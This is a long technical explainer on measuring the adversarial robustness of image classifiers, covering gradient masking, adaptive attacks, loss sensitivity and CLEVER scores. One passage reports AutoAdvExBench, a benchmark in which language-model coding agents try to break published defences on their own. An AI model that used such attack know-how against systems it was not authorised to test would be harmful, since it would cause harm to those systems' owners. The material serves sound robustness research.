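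The collapse is easy to detect with a multi-step attack on held-out images during training, but testing only with FGSM, or only at the end, is risky. In one run that combined FGSM with a noisy start and a consistency term, accuracy under PGD with 10 steps fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The researchers had kept the best earlier version, from epoch 33, which scored 39.21% under AutoAttack.

### Attacks designed for one defence

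AutoAttack runs the same procedures against every model. An attacker who knows how a defence works can do better with an adaptive attack, which is designed for that defence. If a defence rounds every pixel to a few coarse levels, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can keep the rounding when running the network but leave it out when computing gradients, which usually restores a useful direction. If a defence makes random choices, each run gives a different gradient, so the attacker averages the gradients over many runs. This is called expectation over transformation, and AutoAttack-rand, the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, uses it.

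Even a standard attack suite therefore gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because adding another attack can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. A lower bound requires certified accuracy.

A recent example is Habibi and colleagues' network, which processes images with coupled oscillators that start in random states and is trained without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack-rand was 76.63%, using 20 random runs per gradient and averaged over five trained networks. The best earlier randomised defence in their comparison reached 71.29%.

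They then ran several checks for gradient masking, and most of the results were reassuring. Increasing PGD's steps from 10 to 100 steadily lowered accuracy from 79.80% to 76.10%, as expected if the gradients were informative. Square Attack was weaker than the gradient-based attacks, leaving accuracy at 81.81%, as also expected.

But Habibi and colleagues also tested the defended network on adversarial examples made on a different network, an ordinary ResNet-50, and its accuracy fell to 70.59%. This attack never used the defended network's gradients, yet it lowered accuracy about six points further than AutoAttack-rand, which did. That is one of the usual signs of gradient masking. The researchers accept that AutoAttack-rand is not the worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further. At 70.59%, the network no longer leads the earlier defence, although the earlier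 defence might also have lost accuracy under the same test.

### Can gradient masking be measured?

The standard way to look for gradient masking is to check for the warning signs that Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner listed in 2018. Masking is suspected if attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, if an attack with no limit on the perturbation ever fails, or if raising the limit doesn't lower the accuracy. An unlimited attack should always succeed because it can turn any image plain grey. Adversarial Interpolation showed the second sign in Gomes's experiments, where 4% of its images withstood the unlimited attack.

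Such signs mostly give a yes or no, and some of the attacks are slow. Gomes wanted a number that shows how much masking there is. He tried several candidates on 25 CIFAR-10 networks, including the average gradient norm and the error of a linear approximation, and preferred two others:

- FGSM-PGD cosine similarity compares the direction of the FGSM perturbation with that of a 10-step PGD perturbation. A value near 1 means that the gradient at the input already points where the longer search ends up.
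- PGD collinearity compares the perturbations after consecutive PGD steps. A low value means that the attack keeps having to change course.

At 8/255, the cosine similarity was 0.72 for a network trained with PGD, 0.70 for the FGSM network that had not overfitted catastrophically, and 0.07 for the one that had. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter scored 0.45 and 0.48, while the other nine published defences scored between 0.65 and 0.77. The metric therefore identified both defences that AutoAttack had exposed, using a fraction of the computation.

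It is less useful as a verdict on a single network. An ordinary ResNet-18 with no defence scored 0.06, about the same as the collapsed one, so a low value shows that single gradients are misleading but not that a defence has failed. Gomes judged the metrics partly by how well they correlate with the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy, and a comparison of FGSM and PGD directions could hardly fail to correlate with that. He also warns that values depend on the architecture, so each architecture needs a robust network as its reference point, and that the metrics rest on intuition and experiments rather than theory. They work best as a cheap warning that a network needs a stronger attack. (Masking is also at the centre of a dispute about the CLEVER score, which depends on sampled gradients.)

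### Re-testing published defences

The record of published defences gives good reason to take such warnings seriously. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Papers that report such attacks often break eight or more defences at once. *AutoAdvExBench* also introduces a benchmark to test whether language models can break defences on their own.

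The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations from 46 papers, in their original research code, and 24 tidier versions written for a teaching course. An agent (a language model that can write and run code) receives the defence and 1,000 images and must return adversarial versions that change each pixel by no more than a set limit, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The main result is the number of defences whose accuracy falls below half its clean value.

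The best agent on the research code, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this for 11 of the 51 defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 13 of the 24 teaching versions, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 18. Carlini and colleagues caution that a success does not definitively break the published method, because they may have run some defences in simplified form or with poor settings.

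The agent's failures are even weaker evidence that a defence is robust. The agent had to run the network, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM and then attack it with many steps. It completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, so half of its 40 failures came before it had the network running in a usable form. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the language models behind the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Those models date from early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so 11 of 51 is a poor guide to how many of these defences an automated attack would break today.

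## What does loss sensitivity say about robustness?

Loss sensitivity is the average norm of the loss gradient at the test inputs. Computing it requires only one gradient per input and no attack. The term comes from research on whether networks memorise their training data, not on robustness.

### A proxy for memorisation

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on random data, which has no patterns to learn. They had no direct measure of how far a network had memorised a training example x, so they measured how strongly x affected the loss later in training. If Lₜ is the average loss after t updates to the weights, their measure is

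gₜ = ‖∂Lₜ/∂x‖₁.

The quantity gₜ is the rate at which the later loss would change if x had been slightly different when the network trained on it. Under this definition, loss sensitivity is the average of gₜ over the training steps. Computing it requires backpropagating through the training updates, because x affects the later loss through the weights.

Arpit and colleagues tried this on a small network with 1,000 images of digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Only some of the real digits had a high loss sensitivity, while nearly all of the random examples did. Real and random data still behaved differently when every example had its own class, which forced the network to identify each one individually. They concluded that networks probably don't memorise real data, or at least not in the way they have to memorise noise. The l2 and l-infinity norms gave much the same results as l1.

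The same paper measures vulnerability to adversarial examples separately, as the share of data points that have an adversarial example within a fixed l-infinity distance. The search for these examples adds random noise to each gradient step, because the gradient can be zero at a point even though the prediction changes sharply nearby. Any metric that infers robustness from the gradient at a single point has the same problem.

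### The version in ART

ART's documentation cites Arpit and colleagues for its loss sensitivity function, but the function computes a different quantity. Nicolae and colleagues define it for a trained classifier and n test inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ as

LS = (1/n) · Σ ‖∇ₓL(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂.

ART's measure takes the gradient at the input being classified, with the weights fixed, so it describes how a trained network responds to a change in its input. The original measure describes how a training example influenced the network.

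Nicolae and colleagues write that this metric estimates the model's Lipschitz constant from the gradients of the logits, but the formula uses the gradient of the loss. (The online reference for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox refers to "the gradients of the prediction", although the function also takes labels.) The two can differ greatly. In the linear example from the opening section, the margin's gradient has norm 5 and the loss gradient has norm 0.033. An average of slopes at test points is also not a Lipschitz constant, because it can be lower than the steepest slope but never higher.

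### Why a slope should matter

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ whose p-norm is at most ε. If δ is small, the loss changes by about ∇L · δ, the change in a linear function with gradient ∇L. As with the margin earlier, the most that such a function can rise is ε times the dual norm of its gradient, so to first order

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≤ ε · ‖∇L(x)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For an l-infinity attacker, the change that reaches this maximum is the FGSM step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, emphasises that the effects of many small coordinate changes add up coherently. With random noise, these effects would mostly cancel.

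In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested how far the first-order argument holds in practice. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, using several kinds of adversarial training and gradient penalty at different strengths. They plotted each network's average gradient norm against the share of images whose label a PGD attack could change. The points fell almost on a single curve, regardless of training method.

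This is the best evidence that loss sensitivity measures something real, but the conditions were favourable. All the networks shared an architecture, a dataset and an input scale. The attack could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and a first-order argument should work best for small changes.

Their theory also shows why the choice of norm matters. Standard initialisation gives an output neuron connected to d pixels weights of typical size 1/√d. An l-infinity attack of size ε then changes the output by about ε · d · 1/√d = ε√d, so doubling an image's width and height doubles the change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth for a broad class of untrained ReLU networks. They also enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels and found that the l1 norm of the gradient still grew like √d after training, although strong adversarial training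 weakened the effect. In their theory, the gradient's l2 norm doesn't grow with d. ART's l2 score could therefore be the same for a low-resolution model and a high-resolution one, even though the high-resolution model is much more vulnerable to l-infinity attacks.

### One boundary, many scores

Loss sensitivity is not a distance, as the linear example shows. With two classes and a correctly classified input, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, and the norm of its gradient is ‖∇m‖/(1 + eᵐ). At the point (2, 1), this norm is 5/(1 + e⁵), or 0.033. Multiplying both logits by a constant scales the margin and its gradient by that constant but does not move the decision boundary, where the margin is zero.

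| Logits multiplied by | Margin | Norm of the loss gradient (l2) | Minimum adversarial distance (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.189 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.033 | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | about 10⁻²⁰ | 1 |

All four classifiers give the same answer to every input, yet their scores differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁸. The score can rise or fall as the logits grow, because larger logits make the margin steeper but also flatten (saturate) the cross-entropy loss on correctly classified inputs. The same saturation stalled PGD in the previous section.

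Saturation also undermines the first-order argument. The label changes when the loss reaches log 2, about 0.693. With the original logits, the boundary is 1 unit away, but the loss starts at 0.007 and initially rises at only 0.033 per unit, so a linear extrapolation puts the boundary more than 20 units away. The estimate is wrong because the loss steepens as the margin shrinks.

Misclassified inputs cause the opposite problem by inflating the average. If the margin in the example were −5 instead of 5, the gradient norm would be 4.97, about 148 times as large. In a test set with 99 inputs at margin 5 and one at −5, the single misclassified input would supply 60% of the average. Loss sensitivity therefore partly measures accuracy. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) saw this pattern in an adversarially trained image model.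 Its gradient norms formed two clusters, with the misclassified images concentrated at large values.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, worked out what else must hold before a small gradient implies robustness. They use a loss ℓ that stays below a known level ℓ₀ whenever the classification is correct. No adversarial example exists within ε of x if

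(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q ≥ ε,

where ω(ε) is the most by which the loss can exceed its straight-line approximation over a distance ε. So the gradient must be small, the loss must have a long way to rise before the label changes, and the straight-line approximation must be good. Loss sensitivity covers only the first of these. Shrinking the logits lowers the gradient but also closes the gap ℓ₀ − ℓ(x), so nothing is gained.

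The guaranteed distance depends heavily on ω. In the steepening example, the true distance is 0.625. If ℓ is minus the margin and ω describes that one input, the condition holds up to exactly that distance. Finlay and Oberman take the worst case over all inputs, which reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.25. For real networks, they had to estimate ω from samples, so the bound was no longer guaranteed. For one CIFAR-10 network, the estimated bound implied an error rate of at most 19.4% at distance 2/255, but their attacks raised the error rate to 24.9%.

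### Training for a small gradient

If large gradients make a network vulnerable, training could penalise them. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed a penalty on the input gradient in 1991 to help networks generalise, long before anyone was worried about adversarial examples in deep networks. It is closely related to adversarial training. If half the training loss comes from clean inputs and half from inputs attacked with size ε, the first-order argument gives

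½L(x) + ½L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2) · ‖∇L(x)‖_q.

FGSM training is therefore approximately an l1 penalty on the gradient, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out. (Catastrophic overfitting is what happens when that approximation breaks down.)

Early results with such penalties were mixed. Finlay and Oberman reduced the computation the penalty requires by estimating the gradient norm from two nearby values of the loss. They tested the networks with four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their strongest l1 penalty gave 41% robust accuracy, compared with 54% for adversarial training at the same limit. The penalty took less than half the training time and gave higher clean accuracy, 91% compared with 84%.

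Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came closer on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, a modern image model. Training with a penalty on the l1 gradient norm at clean images gave 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and zero for the unpenalised model. Since the penalised model never trained on an attacked image, this is strong evidence that gradients at ordinary inputs can carry information about robustness.

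The penalty's effect depends on the architecture, however. On a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, the same penalty gave only 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy fell to 16.94%. Replacing the ReLUs with GELUs, which have a similar shape but no kink, raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 30.00% and clean accuracy to 60.34%. Adversarial training worked about equally well with either activation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the penalty's failure with ReLUs to the kinks, where the gradient jumps and the penalty gives training no reliable direction.

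A gradient penalty also makes loss sensitivity a less useful test of the resulting model, because the model was trained to have a small gradient. In a comparison over 1,000 images, the adversarially trained Swin model was more robust than the best penalised model but had a slightly higher mean gradient, so choosing the model with the smaller gradient would have favoured the less robust one.

Studies disagree even on whether adversarial training raises or lowers the loss gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found much smaller gradients in adversarially trained models than in standard ones, but *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), which uses gradient norms to select training examples, reports that adversarial training raised the average norm. Saturation may explain the discrepancy, since standard training makes a network very confident on the examples it has fitted, which shrinks the loss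 gradient on those examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw gradient norms fall on the training images and rise on the test images during training, so a score computed on training data can be misleading.

### When a low value is a warning

Gradient masking can make loss sensitivity very low, as in the step-function classifier, and this can also happen on individual images in an undefended network. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a ten-step PGD attack on a standard ResNet-50, it failed on only 0.25% of 10,000 images. The l1 gradient norm averaged 0.030 on those images, compared with 3,021 where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%, so the images with tiny gradients were not robust either.

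Badly calibrated confidence can produce this effect across a whole model. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that extreme over- or underconfidence in language-processing models interferes with the search for adversarial examples. An attacker can undo it by adjusting the temperature, a number that divides the logits before they become probabilities. This is the rescaling in the table above, and it leaves every decision unchanged. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" from training at high temperatures, but only against gradient-based untargeted attacks. That is where masking would also look like success, so the claim needs attacks run after recalibration. (Raina and colleagues do find that a suitable training temperature can improve robustness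 genuinely.)

A norm also discards the gradient's direction, which may be where the masking lies. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers by rewarding correct guesses, some of them made at random. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 5% with ordinary training to 56%, while loss sensitivity, which they call the average gradient norm, fell only from 2.16 to 1.95. The gradient's direction changed more. Successive PGD gradients pointed roughly the same way in the ordinary network (cosine about 0.8) but were unrelated or opposed in the reward-trained one (down to about −0.2).

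Most of the apparent gain disappeared under other attacks. The model's accuracy was 11.96% under Square Attack, compared with 11.6% for the ordinary network, and 8.29% on adversarial examples made on the ordinary network. Zou and colleagues accept that adversarial examples still existed and were only harder to find, yet they cite the smaller gradients as part of the reason for the model's robustness. A 10% drop in gradient size is better read as a sign of how little had changed. Combining their method with adversarial training did improve accuracy under every attack in the AutoAttack comparison, including Square Attack (32.41% against 19.55%).

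### Adding curvature

The slope of the loss doesn't show how quickly the loss steepens, so one might also measure input loss curvature. This is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, but the trace equals that sum only if no eigenvalue is negative. For example, if the eigenvalues are 3 and −3, the trace is 0 but the sum of the absolute values is 6.

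Like the original loss sensitivity, this measure is also used as a proxy for memorisation. Ravikumar and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the training algorithm, that curvature sets an upper bound on how much a network has memorised an example. They also describe earlier work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019), which found that adversarial training lowers curvature and proposed penalising curvature directly.

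Curvature also depends on logit scale. In the linear example, curvature is 0.166 with the original logits, 0.059 after multiplying them by 0.1, and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ after multiplying them by 10. All three classifiers make the same predictions, but the one scaled by 0.1 looks worst by gradient norm and the original looks worst by curvature. Measuring curvature at a point also misses ReLU kinks further away, such as the one that steepens the margin at t = 0.5.

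### Fair comparisons

Two loss sensitivity scores are comparable only if they come from the same held-out images, the same loss and the same input scale. Changing the pixel range from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every gradient by 255 without affecting the network's decisions. Dividing pixels by their standard deviation, a common preprocessing step, also changes the gradient measured after that step. Image size should match too, and the gradient norm should be the dual of the norm that limits the attack.

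The models' confidence also has to be comparable. One way to do this is to choose a temperature for each model that minimises its loss on a separate set of labelled images. Two networks that differ only in the scale of their logits then get the same score. Each model must misclassify at least a few of these images, or its best temperature shrinks towards zero. Reporting correctly and incorrectly classified inputs separately prevents the errors from dominating the average.

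Even with these precautions, the score is best used to track versions of one model during development, with a strong attack to check any large improvement. For estimating distance, the margin divided by the norm of its own gradient is better than a measure based on the loss. The logit scale cancels in this ratio, which gives the correct distance of 1 for all four classifiers in the table. The ratio is still too large whenever the slope steepens on the way to the boundary.

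## How is a CLEVER score computed?

CLEVER divides the margin by an estimate of the largest norm of the margin's gradient in a ball around the input, so it allows for a slope that steepens on the way to the boundary. Weng and colleagues named it CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. "Cross Lipschitz" refers to the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two logits, and extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

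Unlike loss sensitivity, the score does not depend on the scale of the logits.

### The theorem

Let c be the class the network predicts for an input x₀, and j a rival class. The margin is g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), where f_c and f_j are the two logits. Take the ball of all points within distance R of x₀ in the p-norm, and let L be the largest q-norm of the gradient of g in that ball, with 1/p + 1/q = 1 as before. Then class j cannot overtake class c under any change δ with

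‖δ‖ₚ < min(g(x₀)/L, R).

The proof for a smooth margin takes four steps:

1. The straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ stays inside the ball, because δ is shorter than R.
2. By the mean value theorem, there is a point z on that line where g(x₀ + δ) = g(x₀) + ∇g(z) · δ.
3. By Hölder's inequality, ∇g(z) · δ is at least −‖∇g(z)‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ. Since z is in the ball, this is at least −L‖δ‖ₚ.
4. So g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖ₚ, which is positive whenever ‖δ‖ₚ < g(x₀)/L.

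The cap at R is needed because L covers only the ball.

Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko published this local bound in 2017, along with a formula for networks with one hidden layer and softplus units, which are smooth approximations of the ReLU. Such a formula is hard to find for deeper networks. Weng and colleagues simplified the proof, extended it to ReLU networks and proposed a way to estimate L for networks of any depth.

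The extension is necessary because the second step fails if g has a kink between x₀ and x₀ + δ. A line crosses only finitely many kinks of a ReLU network, so we can cut it at each kink and apply the argument to the pieces. On each piece, the margin falls by at most L times the piece's length, and the lengths add up to ‖δ‖ₚ. At the kinks, Weng and colleagues use directional derivatives. Luo and colleagues describe another option, the Clarke subdifferential, which contains every limit of the gradients at nearby smooth points and every weighted average of those limits. Either option makes little difference to the computation, since a randomly chosen point almost never lands exactly on a kink.

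### Extrapolating to the steepest slope

L is the only quantity in the theorem that is hard to compute. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, and an ImageNet image at the usual size has 150,528. Even a grid with just two values per coordinate would have 2⁷⁸⁴ points for MNIST, so searching the ball exhaustively is impossible.

One could instead sample points at random and take the largest gradient norm found. That norm never exceeds L and is usually smaller, so the resulting distance is usually larger than the one L guarantees to be safe. Weng and colleagues use extreme value theory to estimate the gap between the sampled maximum and L.

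The central result is the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, which is roughly a central limit theorem for maxima instead of averages. It applies to the maximum of each batch of independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a non-trivial limit as the batches grow, that limit belongs to one of three families. Each family has a location parameter a and a scale parameter b, and two also have a shape parameter c.

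| Family | Probability that the maximum is at most y | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−exp(−(y − a)/b)) | None |
| Fréchet | exp(−((y − a)/b)⁻ᶜ) for y > a | None |
| Reverse Weibull | exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and 1 from a onwards | a |

Suppose the gradient norms were spread evenly between 0 and 20. The maximum of n draws is at most y with probability (y/20)ⁿ, which for large n is close to exp(−n(20 − y)/20). This is a reverse Weibull distribution with a = 20, b = 20/n and c = 1. With 1,024 draws the average maximum is 19.98, so extrapolation is hardly needed.

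Extrapolation matters when the shape c is larger, because fewer draws then come close to the end-point. Halving the typical gap between the batch maximum and the end-point takes about 2ᶜ times as many draws, which is twice as many when c is 1 and 1,024 times as many when c is 10.

Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because gradient norms in the ball cannot exceed L, and it is the only extreme value family with a finite upper end-point. They use that end-point, a, as the estimate of L. The argument rules out the Fréchet family but does not fully rule out the Gumbel, because some distributions with a finite upper limit thin out so quickly near it that their maxima approach the Gumbel shape.

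ReLU networks raise a further difficulty because they have finitely many linear regions and the gradient is constant within each one, so its norm can take only finitely many values. Large enough batches would then all have the same maximum, L, leaving no variation to fit a distribution to. Weng and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of U ReLUs and d inputs has at most C(U,0) + C(U,1) + … + C(U,d) linear regions, where C(U,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the U units. With two inputs and three units, that is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. For an MNIST network with 100 hidden units, however, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ regions, far too many for any realistic sample to cover. The reverse Weibull distribution is therefore best treated as an approximation whose fit has to be checked.

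In 1996, G. R. Wood and B. P. Zhang had already applied extreme value theory to slopes between pairs of sampled points, for functions of one variable. Weng and colleagues tried that approach on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with random target classes. It gave an average l2 distance of 2.497, compared with 0.146 for CLEVER. The 2.497 figure was too high, because an attack had succeeded at an average distance of 0.372. A slope between two points measures change in only one direction, and in 3,072 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope is typically about 1/55 of the gradient norm. CLEVER avoids this underestimate by computing the full gradient at each point.

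### The algorithm

A targeted score takes an input, a target class j, a norm p, a radius R, a number of batches and a number of samples per batch:

1. Run the network on the input and compute the margin over class j.
2. Draw one batch of points uniformly at random from the ball of radius R.
3. Compute the gradient of the margin at each point by backpropagation, and take its dual norm.
4. Keep only the largest norm in the batch.
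5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every batch.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the a, b and c that make the observed maxima most probable.
7. Divide the margin by the fitted end-point a. The score is this ratio or R, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the margin is 4, the largest gradient norm in any batch is 18 and the fitted end-point is 20. The score is 4/20 = 0.20. Using the largest sampled norm instead would give 4/18, or about 0.22. If the true local Lipschitz constant were 25, the bound would be 4/25 = 0.16, and both figures would be too large.

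The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score over all rival classes. Suppose a third class has a margin of 6 that falls more steeply, giving a fitted end-point of 40. Its targeted score is 6/40 = 0.15, so the untargeted score is also 0.15, even though this class is further behind in logits.

A CLEVER score means little without its norm and target class. Zhang gives an example in *CLEVER*, the documentation for the original code, using a photograph of a bustard and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. The l2 score is 0.132 for the runner-up class (ptarmigan), 0.612 for a randomly chosen class (pay-phone) and 0.644 for the least likely class (chickadee). For the ptarmigan, the l1 score is 0.993 and the l-infinity score is 0.0006.

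With 1,000 classes, computing an untargeted score requires 999 targeted scores. Zhang suggests using the targeted score for the runner-up class as a rough substitute, since that class is usually among the easiest to reach. This can overestimate the untargeted score but not underestimate it, because the untargeted score is the minimum of all the targeted scores, including the runner-up's.

### The radius and the cap

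A score equal to R is censored, meaning that it is capped at a known limit. The ratio of margin to end-point was at least R, but the calculation does not cover larger distances. Averaging censored scores as if they were ordinary measurements understates the mean, so a report should give the share of inputs that reached the cap.

Raising R removes the cap but also brings steeper parts of the function into the ball. In the opening section's steepening example, the guaranteed distance was 0.5 with R = 0.5 but only 0.25 with any larger R. With R = 0.3, it would be capped at 0.3. The best radius ends where the steep stretch begins, but for a real network nobody knows that point in advance. Trying several radii is reasonable if every model being compared goes through the same procedure.

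The radius also determines where the samples come from, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. For CIFAR-10, only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of an l2 ball's volume lies within 99% of its radius. With R = 5, half a million uniform samples will almost certainly all be more than 4.95 from the input, while scores on that dataset are often around 0.1. The estimate of L is therefore based on gradients much farther from the input than the score itself. This makes the score needlessly low if the margin is steeper at that distance, and the samples are likely to miss the steepest region if it is close to the input.

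### Settings and cost

In their 2018 experiments, Weng and colleagues used R = 5 and 500 batches of 1,024 samples, which required 512,000 gradients for each image and target class. They computed targeted scores for 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, with three target classes per image, skipping misclassified images. The cap R had no effect for l-infinity, because pixel values spanned a range of length 1 and so could not change by more than 1.

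They timed one batch on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a 2017 graphics card. Multiplying by 500 gives the times at full settings.

| ImageNet network | One batch of 1,024 samples | 500 batches |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 seconds | 24 minutes |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 seconds | 42 minutes |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 seconds | 74 minutes |

These times are per image and target class. At the ResNet-50 rate, running the targeted algorithm for each of the 999 other classes would take about 29 days for a single image. Newer hardware is much faster, but it must compute the same number of gradients.

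Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave about the same score as 500. Using fewer batches cuts the time on ImageNet to between 2.4 and 15 minutes. The exception was an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, whose output is capped at a set level. Its score kept rising as they added batches. They suggest starting with a small number of batches and doubling it until the score stops changing. This is a sensible check on random error, but a score can also be stable because every batch misses the same steep region.

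### How well does the distribution fit?

Weng and colleagues checked each fit with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between the cumulative curve of the 500 observed maxima and that of the fitted distribution. It gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the maxima came from the fitted distribution. They accepted a fit if its p-value was above 0.05.

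Across 11 networks, three kinds of target and two norms, between 93.3% and 100% of the fits passed. The bounded-ReLU network on MNIST had the lowest rate. For each of the other ten networks, at least 98% of the fits passed in every setting. Weng and colleagues conclude that the reverse Weibull distribution fits well.

That conclusion is too strong. The standard p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the distribution before seeing the data. The fitting procedure set all three parameters to match the same maxima that the test then used, which shrinks the gap. The pass rates show the effect. Even if the distribution were exactly right, a properly calibrated test would reject about 5% of fits by chance, but this test rejected none on the ordinary seven-layer CIFAR-10 network in any of the six settings, each with up to 500 images. A fairer test would simulate many datasets from the fitted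 distribution, refit each one, and compare the observed gap with the simulated gaps.

The published code makes the test more lenient still. Weng and Zhang's *clever.py* starts the fit from seven shape values between 0.1 and 100, because the optimiser can settle on a bad answer if it starts too far from the right shape. It then keeps the result with the highest p-value, but because that p-value was used to choose the fit, it is not an independent check on it. If the highest p-value is below 0.001, the script discards the fit and uses the largest sample, so a table of scores can mix extrapolated and unextrapolated values. The script also leaves out the cap at R, which users have to apply separately.

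A more serious problem is that a good fit to the maxima does not pin down the end-point. Consider two reverse Weibull distributions:

- one with end-point 20, scale 2.8 and shape 20
- one with end-point 24.2, scale 7 and shape 50

The two distributions' cumulative curves are never more than 0.008 apart. With 500 maxima, the standard test rejects a distribution only when the gap is at least about 0.06, so it could not tell them apart. But with a margin of 4, the first gives a score of 0.20 and the second 0.165, because the score depends on how far the curve continues beyond the data, and the two distributions differ there.

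This may also explain some of the trouble that Weng and Zhang had with the optimiser. They report that it sometimes diverged to very large values of all three parameters, so they added a small penalty to prevent this. A reverse Weibull distribution whose location, scale and shape grow together approaches a Gumbel distribution, which has no end-point. One would expect such divergence when the maxima contain little information about where the end-point is. The penalty gives a finite estimate in such cases, but that estimate depends partly on the penalty as well as the data.

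Zhang mentions that scores may vary slightly between runs. Repeating the whole calculation with new samples, or refitting to resampled maxima, would show how much of a score is noise but would not reveal an error that every run shares. Luo and colleagues describe CLEVER as scalable and often tight in practice but without a formal certificate. The underlying theorem is sound, and the certificate is missing only because of this estimation step.

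### Second-order CLEVER

The first-order bound assumes that the margin could fall at its steepest rate all the way from the input. If the margin falls slowly at first and steepens gradually, the bound guarantees a much shorter distance than it could. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives a bound from the slope at the input and a limit on how fast that slope can change.

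Let γ be the margin at the input, b the dual norm of its gradient there, and a the largest norm of its Hessian anywhere in the ball. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ γ − b‖δ‖ₚ − ½a‖δ‖ₚ².

The right-hand side reaches zero at the positive root of a quadratic equation, so the guaranteed distance is

min((−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a, R).

(Weng and colleagues write b with the p-norm in their theorem, but their proof uses the q-norm. The two are the same for l2.)

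Suppose γ = 4, b = 10, a = 20 and R = 0.5. The gradient norm can grow from 10 at the input to at most 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 at the edge of the ball. If it reaches 20, the first-order bound is 0.20, as in the earlier example, and the second-order bound is about 0.31. But the Hessian norm may be large because the margin bends sharply in one small spot. If a = 200 and the gradient norm is still at most 20, the second-order bound drops to about 0.16, while the first-order bound stays at 0.20.

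To estimate a, Weng and colleagues sample points in the ball as before, but compute the norm of the Hessian at each point instead of the norm of the gradient. For l2, they can avoid building the whole matrix by using power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. They implemented only the l2 case. The bound also requires a twice-differentiable margin, so it applies to networks with tanh, sigmoid or softplus activations but not to ReLU networks.

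They compared the two scores on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh units and 72.6% accuracy, using 100 batches of 200 samples for each.

| Target class | Mean first-order score | Mean second-order score | Images with a higher second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% |

The advantage for runner-up classes makes sense because, when the margin is small, the second-order formula is close to γ/b, which depends on the slope at the input and hardly at all on the worst-case curvature elsewhere. Curvature has more influence when the margin is larger. This doesn't explain why the second-order score did better for the least likely class than for a random one.

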